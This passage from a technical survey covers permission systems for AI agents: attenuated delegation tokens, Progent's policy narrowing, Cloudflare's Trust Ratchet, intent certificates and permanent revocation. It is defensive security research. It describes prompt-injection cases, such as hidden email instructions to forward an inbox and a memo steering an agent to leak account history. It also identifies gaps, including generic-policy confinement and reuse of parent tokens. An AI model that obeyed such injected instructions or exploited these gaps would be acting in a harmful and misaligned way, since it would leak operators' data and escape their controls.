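Wei and Xiong prove a more general result. They define authority by its effects, such as money spent or data disclosed, instead of by tool names. Each grant γ has a set C of permitted effects, a set O of obligations that someone must meet first (a review, for instance), a set X of limits on which sources may fill in which details, and validity conditions Δ, such as an expiry date. A grant γ′ is an attenuation of γ when

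C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ implies Δ

The new grant may therefore permit fewer effects and may impose more conditions. The theorem is that if every delegation from a root grant γ0 is an attenuation, then every grant further down the chain is also an attenuation of γ0, and no sequence of actions can obtain permission for an effect outside γ0's set C. The proof is by induction. The root grant is no broader than itself, and each delegation preserves this property because set inclusion is transitive.

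Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. Wei and Xiong's theorem and the model around it require all of the following:

- An enforcement point verifies the credential for every delegation and confirms that the step is an attenuation.
- Grants are the only source of authority. If a helper also has an old password for the bank, the theorem puts no limit on what it can do with that password.
- Grants, delegation credentials and the descriptions of what each tool does all arrive with valid signatures, and nothing the agent reads as data can count as authority.
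- Every effect passes through an enforcement point, which applies the full test and refuses any call whose effects it doesn't know.
- Each credential spells out the permitted effects, where a vague label such as "payments" would not be enough, and the enforcement point is able to evaluate them.
- When several agents share a budget, the enforcement points reserve money from it atomically, so that two agents can't both claim the same remaining amount.
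- The attacker does not control the services that issue grants, sign tool descriptions or track budgets, or the code of the enforcement points, and cannot break the cryptography or the security hardware.

Even then, the theorem covers only what the enforcement points permit. It limits what actually happens only if each tool's signed description includes everything the tool can do. If the payment tool also sent a copy of each invoice to an outside analytics firm, and its description omitted this, every check could succeed while data leaked. Wei and Xiong regard this as the hardest assumption to satisfy, since companies can't see inside most outside services.

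The theorem also limits each delegate separately unless the budget is shared, so two agents that may each make one purchase can make two.

### Measurements

Checking attenuated tokens takes very little time:

| Source | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Birgisson and colleagues | Verifying a macaroon, in Python | 96.3 microseconds |
| Suresh and Gao | Processing a three-level delegation chain | 151.4 microseconds (median of 10,000 runs) |
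| Dantuluri and Sundi | Authorizing one call | 2.6 microseconds (200,000 calls on a laptop) |

The researchers used different machines and did different amounts of work per check, so their figures don't show which design is fastest. But all the times are negligible compared with the few hundred milliseconds or more that a language model typically takes to choose an action. Public-key tokens have become much more practical since 2014, when Birgisson and colleagues needed 54 milliseconds to generate a pair of RSA keys, compared with 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC. AgentCap, which uses a newer signature scheme, issues a signed token in a median of 66.9 microseconds.

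Evidence that attenuation stops attacks is more limited. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a server between agents and their tools, in about 160 lines of Python. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new, narrower token that works only for the recipient. They generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions and assumed an attacker had taken over the recipient. The attacker could reach all 8,100 actions with a shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

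That contrast mostly reflects the setup. The helper could reach exactly the actions in its assigned task, so the average of 1.5 actions is the average size of the tasks the researchers generated. A company with broader tasks would get a larger number. The more useful finding is that the helper's reach did not grow with the size of the environment.

The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens and withstood 11 deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove caveats and to use the child of a revoked token. Random guesses have essentially no chance of matching an HMAC, so the 200,000 rejections mainly show that the program handles malformed tokens correctly. As the researchers expected, one further attack succeeded, in which the thief of a token could also impersonate the agent it belonged to.

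Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent. Across 949 attacks, the success rate fell from 33.23% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% for the older GPT-4o. On tasks without an attack, completion rates fell by 7.2 and 3.1 percentage points, respectively. These results provide little evidence about attenuation, because they come from the whole system, including its checks on where payees and other details came from, and the benchmark is not mainly about delegation between agents. In separate tests of delegation, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to increase delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The system's own designers devised these attempts, which are a useful check on the code, but nobody has yet shown how well the delegation chains withstand attackers who adapt to them.

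### The parent token still works

Neil Madden (2026) objected on the IETF's OAuth mailing list the day Niyikiza posted the June draft. When a macaroon's holder adds a caveat, the new digest replaces the old one, so the recipient can't recover the broader token. Madden pointed out that deriving a child token in Niyikiza's format removes nothing and that the parent token remains valid. He asked what would stop the last agent in a chain from sending the root token back to an earlier agent and having it accepted. The last agent could try this because it has copies of all the parent tokens, which it needs to present the chain.

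Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose. An agent that coordinates others often derives several narrow tokens for different helpers and still needs its own authority to continue working. A helper can't use a copied parent token because each token is tied to its holder's private key, which must sign every call.

The reply works for the invoice agent. Suppose the Alder agent cuts the chain down to the root token and asks to pay 500. The enforcement point requires a signature from the invoice agent's key, which the Alder agent doesn't have. The Alder agent would need the same key to create a new child of the root token with a limit of 500. But if the two agents run on the same machine and the Alder agent can read the invoice agent's key, it can use the full limit of 500. Macaroons have a similar weakness, since a helper that can read the invoice agent's digest s1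 can use the broader macaroon.

Macaroons and Niyikiza's tokens still differ when an agent wants to restrict itself. Before opening a suspicious email, the invoice agent could add the caveat "amount ≤ 50" to its own macaroon and delete the old version. If the email then hijacked the agent, the attacker would find only the narrower token. With Niyikiza's tokens, deleting the parent would not be enough if another agent had a copy, because the invoice agent would still have the key that makes the copy usable. The agent would have to switch to a new key and destroy the old one. Niyikiza agreed that the format lacks this property of macaroons and promised to add a comparison to the draft. The June version predates the exchange and doesn't include one.

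Deleting a token is also a weak safeguard, whichever format the company uses. The payment service cannot detect that the invoice agent deleted its old macaroon, so it will accept any copy that survives in a log or backup. The company also cannot rely on a hijacked agent to delete its token.

Attenuation therefore protects the company from the recipient of a token, but not from the agent that passed it on. After the invoice agent gives its helpers limits of 100, it can still pay 500 itself, and so can anyone who takes control of it. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and recommends short token lifetimes, which limit the damage, but the old token still works until it expires. To cut the invoice agent's own limit to 100 immediately, the company has to make the payment service stop accepting the token for 500.

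## Permissions that only shrink while a task runs

The enforcement point can hold an agent's current policy and replace it with a narrower one while a task runs. Operating systems have supported such one-way changes for decades.

### One-way switches in operating systems

In 1969, Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described a system for handling classified files on an IBM mainframe. For each job, it recorded the level of the most sensitive file the job had opened so far. If A_h(e) is the recorded level after the job's e-th file access, and A_f is the level of the file it has just opened, then

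A_h(e) = max(A_h(e − 1), A_f)

The record started at the lowest level and could only rise. A second record collected the special compartments of the files, such as cryptography, and never dropped one. Weissman called these records the high-water mark, after the ring that bathwater leaves at its highest level. Whenever the job created a file, the system labeled it with the current mark, so every file a job created after opening a Secret file was labeled Secret or higher. The mark could never exceed the job's clearance, which was the lower of the user's clearance and the terminal's.

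The mark restricted who could read what the job wrote next, but not what the job itself could read. For an agent that has just read something confidential, restricting who can read its output is usually more important. The drawback is that harmless output gets the high label too.

OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, lets a running program give up its own rights. According to OpenBSD's *PLEDGE(2)*, the manual page for the pledge system call, a program lists which of about three dozen groups of operations it will still need, such as writing files or using the network. The other groups become unavailable, and the system normally kills the program if it tries to use one. The program can call pledge again to shorten the list, but it cannot restore a group it has given up. However, if the program starts another program in its place, the new one runs with no pledge unless the old one set restrictions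 for it in advance.

On Linux, any process can set a bit named no_new_privs, which its child processes inherit and which nobody can unset. From then on, starting another program cannot give the process privileges that it could not have obtained otherwise. The bit does not block other ways of gaining privileges, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*. For example, a process that already has enough privilege can still change its user identity.

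Both switches also rely on the programmer knowing what the program will need later. Nobody knows this in advance for an agent with a free-form task, so Progent has a language model determine it as the task runs.

### How Progent changes a policy

Progent's allow and deny rules can set conditions on a tool's arguments, using comparisons, list membership, text patterns and combinations of these. A language model writes the initial policy from the list of available tools and the user's request alone, so an attacker who controls only emails or web pages cannot influence that policy.

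After each tool call, Progent can revise the policy:

1. A model decides whether the call might require a change. It sees the tools, the user's request and the call, but not the result.
2. If a change might be necessary, a model writes a complete new policy P′. This time it also reads the result and the current policy P.
3. A solver tests whether A(P′) is contained in A(P).
4. If it is, Progent adopts P′ automatically. If it isn't, P′ is an expansion, and Progent keeps P unless an approver accepts the change.

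Hiding the result in step 1 keeps a new injection from triggering an update. The protection is incomplete because an agent that read an injection earlier may have copied some of it into the arguments of its latest call. The approver in step 4 can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a fixed setting that accepts or refuses everything.

In the example of Alice's to-do list, the initial policy permits only a search for her email. Once the agent has read the email, the model proposes adding tools to read recent mail, look up the user's Slack account and post a message there. This expansion needs approval. The lookup then returns the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that one recipient, which Progent applies without approval. The agent then reads the email with the hidden instruction to forward the inbox. The model may ignore the instruction, but if it follows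 it and proposes adding send_email, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

The solver is an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, let Φ_P(v) be the condition that policy P permits a call with arguments v, meaning that no deny rule matches the call and at least one allow rule does. The change from P to P′ is a narrowing if, for every tool,

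Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v) for all v

To test this, the solver can look for a counterexample, which is a call that P′ permits and P does not. Suppose the model proposes cutting the invoice agent's payment limit from 500 to 50. A counterexample would have to be a payment both at most 50 and above 500, which is impossible, so Progent applies the cut. If the model proposes replacing a supplier's old address with a new one, a message to the new address is a counterexample, and the change needs approval. The solver compares the calls each policy permits, so neither the number of rules nor the model's reasons for the change affect the result.

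Shi and colleagues formally define P′ as an expansion whenever A(P) does not contain A(P′). Earlier in their paper, they informally describe an expansion as a change that makes the allowed set "strictly larger". The two definitions differ when neither policy allows everything the other does, as with Q (payments of up to 100 to any supplier) and R (up to 500, but only to Alder). Under the informal description, a move from Q to R would count as a narrowing and take effect automatically. Progent's algorithm uses the formal definition and would require approval, but a developer who worked from the informal description could easily let the change through without it.

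Progent accepts or refuses each proposal as a whole, so refusing an expansion can also block a narrowing. Suppose the model reads a suspicious email and proposes both cutting the payment limit from 500 to 50 and adding a stranger's address. The added address makes the whole proposal an expansion. If the approver refuses it, the address isn't added, but the limit also stays at 500. An attacker who could get the model to add something unacceptable to every proposal could block narrowings this way. Progent could avoid this by adopting the overlap of the current and proposed policies, which is always a narrowing, and asking for approval only for the rest.

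### Why the allowed set cannot grow

Shi and colleagues call Progent's guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the allowed set cannot grow without explicit approval. Let P0 be the policy immediately after the latest approved expansion, or the initial policy if there hasn't been one, and let P1, P2 and so on be the policies after each later update. A short induction shows that A(Pn) ⊆ A(P0) for every n until somebody approves another expansion.

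The claim is true for n = 0, because every set contains itself. Now suppose it is true for some n. At the next update, there are two possibilities:

- Progent keeps the current policy, so A(Pn+1) = A(Pn).
- Progent adopts a new policy that has passed the solver's test, so A(Pn+1) ⊆ A(Pn).

Either way, A(Pn+1) ⊆ A(Pn). Since A(Pn) ⊆ A(P0), it follows that A(Pn+1) ⊆ A(P0), which completes the induction. The same argument works starting from any later policy, so the policy is monotonic between one approved expansion and the next.

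The proof holds even if the attacker controls the model that writes the policies. It assumes that the solver gives correct answers, that Progent translates the rules into logic correctly, and that nothing else can edit the policy.

An approved expansion starts a new chain. Progent compares each proposal only with the current policy, so it treats a call it removed ten minutes ago like one it never permitted. If it cuts the invoice agent's limit from 500 to 50 and a reviewer later approves 500, the agent regains its old limit. The policy is monotonic for a whole task only if nobody approves an expansion, and operators may reasonably disagree about whether to allow such approvals.

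### The gap in "generic confinement"

A company can also give Progent a hand-written generic policy G that stays fixed across all tasks. Shi and colleagues state that G limits what the task's policy P can allow, so that A(G, P) ⊆ A(G), where A(G, P) is the allowed set of the two policies together. They call this property generic confinement, but their algorithm for combining the policies does not guarantee it.

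The algorithm checks G's rules first and applies P's rules only if none of G's match the call. G alone blocks unmatched calls by default, so an unmatched call is not in A(G). But P may allow that call, which puts it in A(G, P) and contradicts the claim.

Suppose the company wants to make sure that no task can ever pay more than 500, and the current task's policy allows payments only to Birch, mistakenly with a limit of 1,000. There are two natural ways to write the generic rule, with very different results:

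| Generic rule | Paying Birch 900 | Paying Alder 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow payments of up to 500 | Goes through, because G has no matching rule and P allows it | Goes through, because G allows it and P has no say |
| Deny payments above 500 | G blocks it | P blocks it |

The allow rule doesn't cap payments at 500, and it also prevents the task's policy from narrowing anything below 500. The deny rule does what the company wanted. If N(G) is the set of calls that no rule in G matches, the combined allowed set is

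A(G, P) = A(G) ∪ (A(P) ∩ N(G))

The algorithm does guarantee that no task policy can permit a call that a generic deny rule blocks. An operator who wants a real upper limit on permissions must write it as deny rules or combine policies differently. In the method of Millstone and colleagues, for example, the second policy can only reduce what the first permits.

Monotonic confinement still holds despite this problem. G never changes during a task, so the combined allowed set cannot grow when A(P) shrinks. But the agent can still make every call that G allows, however narrow the task's policy becomes.

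### Progent's test results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. In the main runs, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o served both as the agent and as the model that wrote the policies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Benchmark | Setting | Attack success |
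|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defense | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Initial policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | All updates accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Narrowings applied, expansions refused | Slightly lower than with all updates accepted |
| AgentDojo | Human review of the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | No defense | 70.3% |
| ASB | All updates accepted automatically | 3.9% |

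The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

In the runs that produced the headline results, 1.0% and 3.9%, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user who agrees to everything. The solver's verdict therefore made no difference to what the agent could do, so the results do not measure the monotonic guarantee. The low rates are evidence that GPT-4o usually writes sensible policies, even after reading an attacker's text. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which the model writes before it reads any such text.

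Refusing all expansions enforces a monotonic policy for the whole task. It gave the lowest attack success rate of any automatic setting, but the rate was only 1.0% even with every expansion approved, so the guarantee could prevent few additional attacks. The guarantee would matter more against attacks that regularly fool the policy-writing model. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack designed to do this, including an injection that told the model to permit the attacker's tools, but these raised the success rate only marginally, even with every expansion approved. The proof therefore supports monotonic confinement more strongly than these experiments do.

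The 0% for human review depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness, would never allow unrestricted use of a tool such as send_money, and would reject any malicious address. This reviewer also removed inappropriate rules from the initial policy. The result is a good estimate of what Progent can achieve with a very attentive reviewer, but a busy employee might do much worse.

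The reviewer would have little to read, since only 6% of policy updates were expansions. That is a share of updates, not tasks, and it probably depends on the benchmark. Many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly, so the model can include most of the necessary permissions at the start. Defenses tend to work less well when an agent discovers its next steps as it goes. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, all the GPT-4o-based defenses in the comparison completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. For this kind of work, more than 6% of updates would probably need approval.

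On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, the attack success rate fell to zero. On AgentDojo, they left out two attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent does not try to stop misuse within granted permissions.

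Fewer attacks succeed against stronger models, so Progent has fewer to block. When the agent was Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defense and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. The tested models with known release dates are all from 2024 or 2025 and well behind the current frontier, so the improvement may be larger or smaller with a new agent.

Other researchers have found similar security but more unfinished tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted rerun of Progent's released code on AgentDojo, in which 24 of 629 attacks (3.8%) succeeded and the agent completed 59 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test with a weaker open-weight model, in which standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time. Under attack, the share of tasks completed fell from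 47.5% to 20.8% for Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% for office work, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, no better than the standard one, but the researchers caution that this may only mean their attack was weak.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) offers an explanation for some of the lost work. On its benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks, but the agent's utility score was only 69.2%. Some legitimate tasks and some attacks involved writing to the same person, Lily. A rule about recipients can only permit or block messages to Lily, whatever the agent's reason for writing. Permitting them lets the attack succeed, while blocking them prevents the agent from finishing the legitimate work. SecureClaw and Agent-Sentry compete with Progent, so their designers had less reason than Shi and colleagues to get the best out of it.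 But the same drop in completed tasks appears in the test with the open-weight model, so operators should take it seriously.

### The Trust Ratchet

Progent's loop finishes updating the policy before the agent reads the latest result. This order is harder to guarantee when an agent has several calls running at once or when separate systems control its tools and network connections. For example, the agent might receive a confidential report through one system while another still allows it to message outsiders.

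The Trust Ratchet is designed to prevent this. It is part of an access-control design from Cloudflare, which runs a large internet security network. Silverlock describes the design in *The Agent Access Model*. The design came out on August 5, 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week*. It is a reference architecture, a plan for others to build from, and comes with no test results.

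In this design, people write a template in advance for each type of task, and no model proposes policy changes. When a task starts, the system takes the overlap of the template with the permissions of the agent service and of whoever started the task, then applies the rules of the data's owners. The result is the task's ceiling. The operator's policy also lists protected events, such as reading a confidential record, along with the permissions each event removes and the components that must enforce the change.

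When a protected event occurs, the system goes through these steps:

1. The harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, holds the response so that the model cannot see it yet.
2. The system records the new, more restricted state. It handles such changes one at a time so that two of them cannot conflict.
3. Every enforcement point stops using the old state, clears its cached decisions and acknowledges the new state. The harness cancels outstanding calls or lets them finish, and the network closes open connections or authorizes them again.
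4. Once every acknowledgment has arrived, the harness releases the response to the model.

The harness keeps the response blocked if an acknowledgment is missing or late, or if any step produces an error. A single broken component can therefore stop the whole task, but a failure cannot leave the model with both confidential data and an outbound route that should have closed. When a response's sensitivity depends on its content, the harness holds the whole response until the system has classified it. If the system cannot classify a task's inputs, the task either starts in the restricted state or does not start.

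Permissions that the ratchet has removed return only in a newly authorized task, isolated from the old one. Nobody can lift the restriction on a task that is still running, and renewing the agent's credential doesn't lift it either. The agent could otherwise evade the restriction by passing its confidential data to the new task. To prevent this, the data must keep a classification at least as strict as the one it had, and the new task starts with the matching restrictions unless an authorized process has lowered the classification. This resembles the high-water mark, except that the mark follows data from one task to the next.

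Silverlock illustrates the design with a finance team's nightly reconciliation agent. The agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor for certain exceptions.

At t = 0, the system sets a ceiling that lasts ten minutes and issues a credential tied to a key that the model never receives. At t = 1, the agent requests the processor's report. The policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it while the enforcement points switch to the restricted state. The agent's permissions change as follows:

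| Action | At the start | Once the agent has the report |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the processor's report service | Permitted | Blocked |
| Open a support case with the processor | Permitted | Blocked |
| Read the two ledgers | Permitted | Permitted |
| Post the summary to the finance channel | Permitted | Permitted |

The agent now receives the report and reads the ledgers. At t = 2, it reads a memo in which an attacker has told it to attach the full account history to a support case for audit purposes. The agent tries to do this, but the harness refuses the call because of the restricted state. A ceiling alone would have let the call through, since the task's original ceiling allowed opening a support case. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network blocks that too.

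The attacker might instead try to smuggle the data out in the summary. To make this difficult, the summary has a fixed format with only a status and some totals, and no free text, and the agent cannot choose where to send it. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak if an attacker took over the finance channel, the format allowed too much, or the agent found a path that no enforcement point covers.

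A drawback in this example is that the agent loses the ability to open a support case before it can compare the report with the ledgers. If the comparison turns up a discrepancy that the processor needs to hear about, somebody has to authorize a new task. Silverlock predicts that broad restrictions will block some legitimate work, especially at first, and suggests using the blocked calls as evidence when people revise the template. Any revision applies only to future tasks. Repeated refusals alone don't justify a revision, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

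### A "monotone" policy that can grow again

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "monotone" for a weaker guarantee. Its system starts from a static policy, which covers everything a company ever permits an agent to do. For each request, the system creates a short-lived certificate listing the types of action, resources and limits that the user's message justifies. The certificate can remove permissions from the policy but cannot add any. The proof is immediate, because the system accepts a call only if both the policy and the certificate permit it.

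This makes the static policy an upper limit. The agent's permissions can grow as well as shrink within that limit, because certificates expire and the system issues new ones. Zhu and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user picks. The certificate for the search allows only reading and summarizing. After the user picks a record, a new certificate allows the agent to delete it. This expands the agent's permissions, though they stay within the limit.

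The expansion is reasonable here because the user has just asked for the deletion, but the ceiling would not prevent an unreasonable expansion if the system misread a request. The more recent *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also lets an agent's authority rise as well as fall, up to a declared ceiling. It calls that authority "bidirectional, non-monotonic", a label that would also fit Zhu and Wang's system.

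Zhu and Wang first ran 176 scripted tasks without a language model, 74 of them attacks or ambiguous requests. They flagged any of these 74 in which the agent could see a dangerous tool that the request didn't justify, or the system accepted a call that went beyond the request. They flagged all 74 under the static policy alone and none with certificates they had written themselves. The underlying system already held risky actions for review, so no unsafe action went through in either condition, and the improvement was in what the agent could see and propose.

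The next test was harder. Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, wrote the certificates and chose the calls in 306 trials:

| Type of trial | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous request | 198 | The system accepted 40 unsafe drafts and executed none of them |
| Legitimate request | 108 | The agents completed none without review, and 36 ended as drafts for review |

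The absence of unsafe executions is less reassuring because the system also completed no legitimate tasks without review. The 40 unsafe drafts all stayed within the static policy, so the monotone guarantee held but did not stop them. In 24 of them, the agent asked for more than the user had requested, such as a larger amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. The other 16 disguised a harmful action as the creation of an ordinary record.

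The models were much better at recognizing the type of action a user wanted than at setting exact limits. In a separate test, they identified the type correctly in 73% to 85% of tasks but the right resources in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang then designed a stricter check that converts the certificate's limits to a standard form and rejects any call it cannot match to them. Applied to the records of the earlier trials, it would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but allowed only 15 of the 36 legitimate ones. They designed the check after studying the failures in those trials, so it may well perform worse on new ones.

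Progent depends on the same skill when a model writes its initial policy. The solver can compare a new policy with the previous one, but not with what the user meant. If the user wanted a limit of 500 but the initial policy allows payments of 5,000, each later policy can pass the containment test and still allow them.

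## Revocation that stays in force

A lasting revocation needs a record of withdrawn permissions, which Progent does not keep. The company also has to decide what happens to permissions the agent has passed on, to work it has already started, and to saved copies of the agent itself.

### Whom a revocation reaches, and whether a new grant can undo it

An order to "revoke the small-bills agent's right to pay" is ambiguous. Suppose the company's finance office granted this right directly, and the invoice agent also granted it, using authority that came from the finance office. The small-bills agent has since passed the right on to the Alder agent. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocations by three choices, which they drew from existing database systems:

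| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: the Alder agent keeps its right | Global: the Alder agent loses its right too |
| Dominance | Weak: the invoice agent's grant to the small-bills agent survives | Strong: that grant goes too, because the invoice agent's authority depends on the finance office |
| Resilience | Delete: the grant disappears, and somebody can make a new one | Negative: a ban overrides the grant until somebody removes the ban |

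The three choices, with two options each, give eight kinds of revocation. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) explains when each kind of propagation makes sense. If an employee moves to another job, the permissions they gave to colleagues should usually survive. If the employee abused their rights, those permissions should be revoked too. A hijacked agent is more like the employee who abused their rights, which suggests also revoking the permissions it gave to others.

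Cramer and colleagues also spell out the schemes step by step. Every right begins with a source of authority, here the finance office, and an agent may delegate a right only while an unbroken chain of grants connects it to that source. A weak global delete works like this:

1. Delete the revoker's grant to the agent.
2. If anyone has lost the right to delegate as a result, delete the grants they made.
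3. Repeat step 2 until nobody else loses the right to delegate.

A weak local delete removes only the first layer of these further grants and reissues them in the revoker's name, so the Alder agent would hold its right directly from the finance office.

A negative revocation issues a ban that makes the old grants inactive but leaves them in the records. Cramer and colleagues intend it for temporary blocks, since deleting the ban restores the old permissions. In their version, a ban directly affects only the grants of whoever issued it. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini describe a stronger ban, which overrules any new grant to the same agent for as long as the ban exists. They point out that such a ban cannot be weak, because a weak revocation by definition leaves other people's grants alone.

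The finance office therefore needs a strong, global and negative revocation to cut off a hijacked agent permanently. It also needs a rule, not included in the classification, that nobody may remove the ban.

Cramer and Casini found that the result of a revocation can depend on timing. Suppose the finance office has granted the right to pay to both the small-bills agent and the Alder agent, and the small-bills agent is about to grant it to the Alder agent as well. If the finance office performs a strong global delete on the small-bills agent before that second grant, the Alder agent keeps the right it got from the finance office. If the delete comes after the second grant, the Alder agent loses the right entirely, even though the finance office had also granted it directly. Agents can act within milliseconds of one another, so a company should prefer a method that gives the same result in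 either order.

### The certificate hold

A suspension is a revocation that somebody can lift. The best-known example comes from the digital certificates that websites and other computers use to prove their identity. An issuer that no longer trusts a certificate adds it to a revocation list, which browsers and other clients can check. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard for these lists, lets the issuer give a reason for each entry. One of the reasons is a "hold", which suspends the certificate.

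A certificate on hold may later return to service or be permanently revoked, according to *X509RevocationReason.cs*, a source file from the .NET programming platform. Wikipedia's *Certificate revocation list* gives the example of a user who is unsure whether they have lost a private key. If the key turns up and nobody else had access to it, the issuer can take the certificate off the revocation list.

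Holds cause trouble because suspended certificates share a list with permanently revoked ones. To end a hold, the issuer publishes a short update that removes the entry. A client that ignores such updates, or relies on an old copy of the full list, keeps rejecting a certificate that is valid again. Holds also make tampering harder to notice, because a missing entry may have been removed legitimately when a hold ended.

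The CA/Browser Forum (2012), where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules for website certificates, voted that November to ban entries for suspended certificates. The ban is still in the rules, according to Mozilla, and issuers also may not remove a revocation entry before the certificate expires. An issuer that revokes a website's certificate because of a lost key therefore cannot reinstate it if the key turns up, and the website needs a new certificate.

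Operators of agents will often want to suspend a permission temporarily, because many alarms turn out to be false. A strictly monotonic policy doesn't allow this, since lifting a suspension expands the agent's permissions. An operator who accepts a weaker policy can keep suspensions and permanent revocations on separate lists and allow a call only if its permission is on neither. Lifting a suspension by mistake then cannot undo a permanent revocation.

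### A set that only grows

The usual way to make revocation permanent is to give every grant a unique identifier and keep a set R of revoked identifiers. The operator can add to R but never remove anything from it, so R_t ⊆ R_{t+1} at every time t. To restore access, the operator issues a new grant with a new identifier and leaves the old identifier in R.

Delegation requires one more step. Each grant carries a lineage L(g), which contains its own identifier and those of all the grants it derives from. The enforcement point accepts a grant g only if

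L(g) ∩ R = ∅

Suppose the company's records contain four grants of the right to pay Alder:

| Grant | From | To | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | Finance office | Invoice agent | {g1} |
| g2 | Invoice agent | Small-bills agent | {g1, g2} |
| g3 | Small-bills agent | Alder agent | {g1, g2, g3} |
| g4 | Finance office | Alder agent | {g4} |

If the company adds g2 to R, g2 and g3 stop working, while g1 and g4 still work. This is true whether the small-bills agent issued g3 just before or just after the revocation, because g3's lineage contains g2 either way. This avoids the timing problem that Cramer and Casini found. If the revocation turns out to be a mistake, the invoice agent can issue g5, with the lineage {g1, g5}. The small-bills agent then has its right back, but it would have to delegate to the Alder agent again because g3 still doesn't work.

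Revoking g2 does not stop someone else from granting the small-bills agent the same right. To prevent that, the company can put the agent's identifier in R and have the enforcement point check the holder's identity as well as the grant.

Large companies usually have several enforcement points, each with its own copy, or replica, of R. Replicas can miss messages or receive them late, twice or in the wrong order. These errors do no lasting harm if the set only grows, because two replicas can merge their sets by taking the union. If one has {g2} and the other has {g4}, both end up with {g2, g4}. Unions give the same result in any order and any grouping, and repeating one changes nothing. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves the same properties for a similar operation that combines reports from different services.

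If operators could also remove identifiers, the order of messages would matter. Suppose the company revokes g2 and later restores it. A replica that receives the messages in that order ends up accepting g2, but one that receives them in reverse ends up rejecting it. The replicas would need a trustworthy way to order the messages, and an attacker who could resend an old "restore" message might bring back a permission that the company had since revoked again.

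Replicas agree only after they have exchanged and merged their sets. Until then, a replica that missed a revocation still accepts the revoked grant. Proving that a copy of the set is current is a separate problem. The set also grows over time. The rules for website certificates suggest a safe way to limit it, which is for the operator to drop a grant's identifier once the grant has expired. The enforcement point would reject an expired grant anyway.

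### Work that outlives its permission

Adding an identifier to R blocks later calls that use it, but work the agent has already started may continue. Suppose the invoice agent queues a payment of 400 for a separate worker program to carry out. The company then cancels the agent's task, receives an acknowledgment, revokes the agent's credential and confirms that its process has stopped. An hour later, the worker still makes the payment, because the queue accepted the job before the revocation and nothing checks the permission again.

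Zhu and Wang designed a shutdown protocol for cases like this. They note that two common agent protocols, MCP and A2A, treat cancellation as a request for cooperation, so an acknowledgment does not prove that the work has stopped. Deleting everything connected to the invoice agent would go too far, because the same worker might also serve a payroll agent under a separate grant. But leaving the worker alone could let it keep acting on the invoice agent's old authority.

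Their goal is root-scoped quiescence, a state in which one original grant, called the root, can no longer cause any new protected action. The definition uses two kinds of events. The cut, c, is the moment when the company retires the root. The fence, b_p, is the moment when enforcement point p begins to reject everything that relies on that root. If x ≺ y means that x happens before y, the root is quiescent when all of these conditions hold:

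- At every enforcement point p on a list that the company fixed at the cut, the fence follows the cut, so c ≺ b_p.
- Every accepted action k that relies on the root, and that was unfinished at the cut or arrived between the cut and the fence, satisfies k ≺ b_p and has a receipt.
- No enforcement point accepts an action that relies on the root after its fence.
- All other work that depends on the root has ended or has moved to an independent grant, and every message between services that relied on the root has a recorded outcome.

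A quiescent system may still be busy with work under other roots. Quiescence also doesn't reverse anything. If the bank accepts the payment of 400 after the cut but before its own fence, the money leaves the account, and the final certificate accounts for it.

To decide which work may continue, the protocol records every minimal set of roots that can authorize each item. If the worker's job has the sets {A} and {B}, either root alone is enough. When the company retires A, the job can switch to B in a single step that repeats the authorization check and leaves the operation unchanged. If the only set is {A, B}, the job needs both roots and must end when the company retires A.

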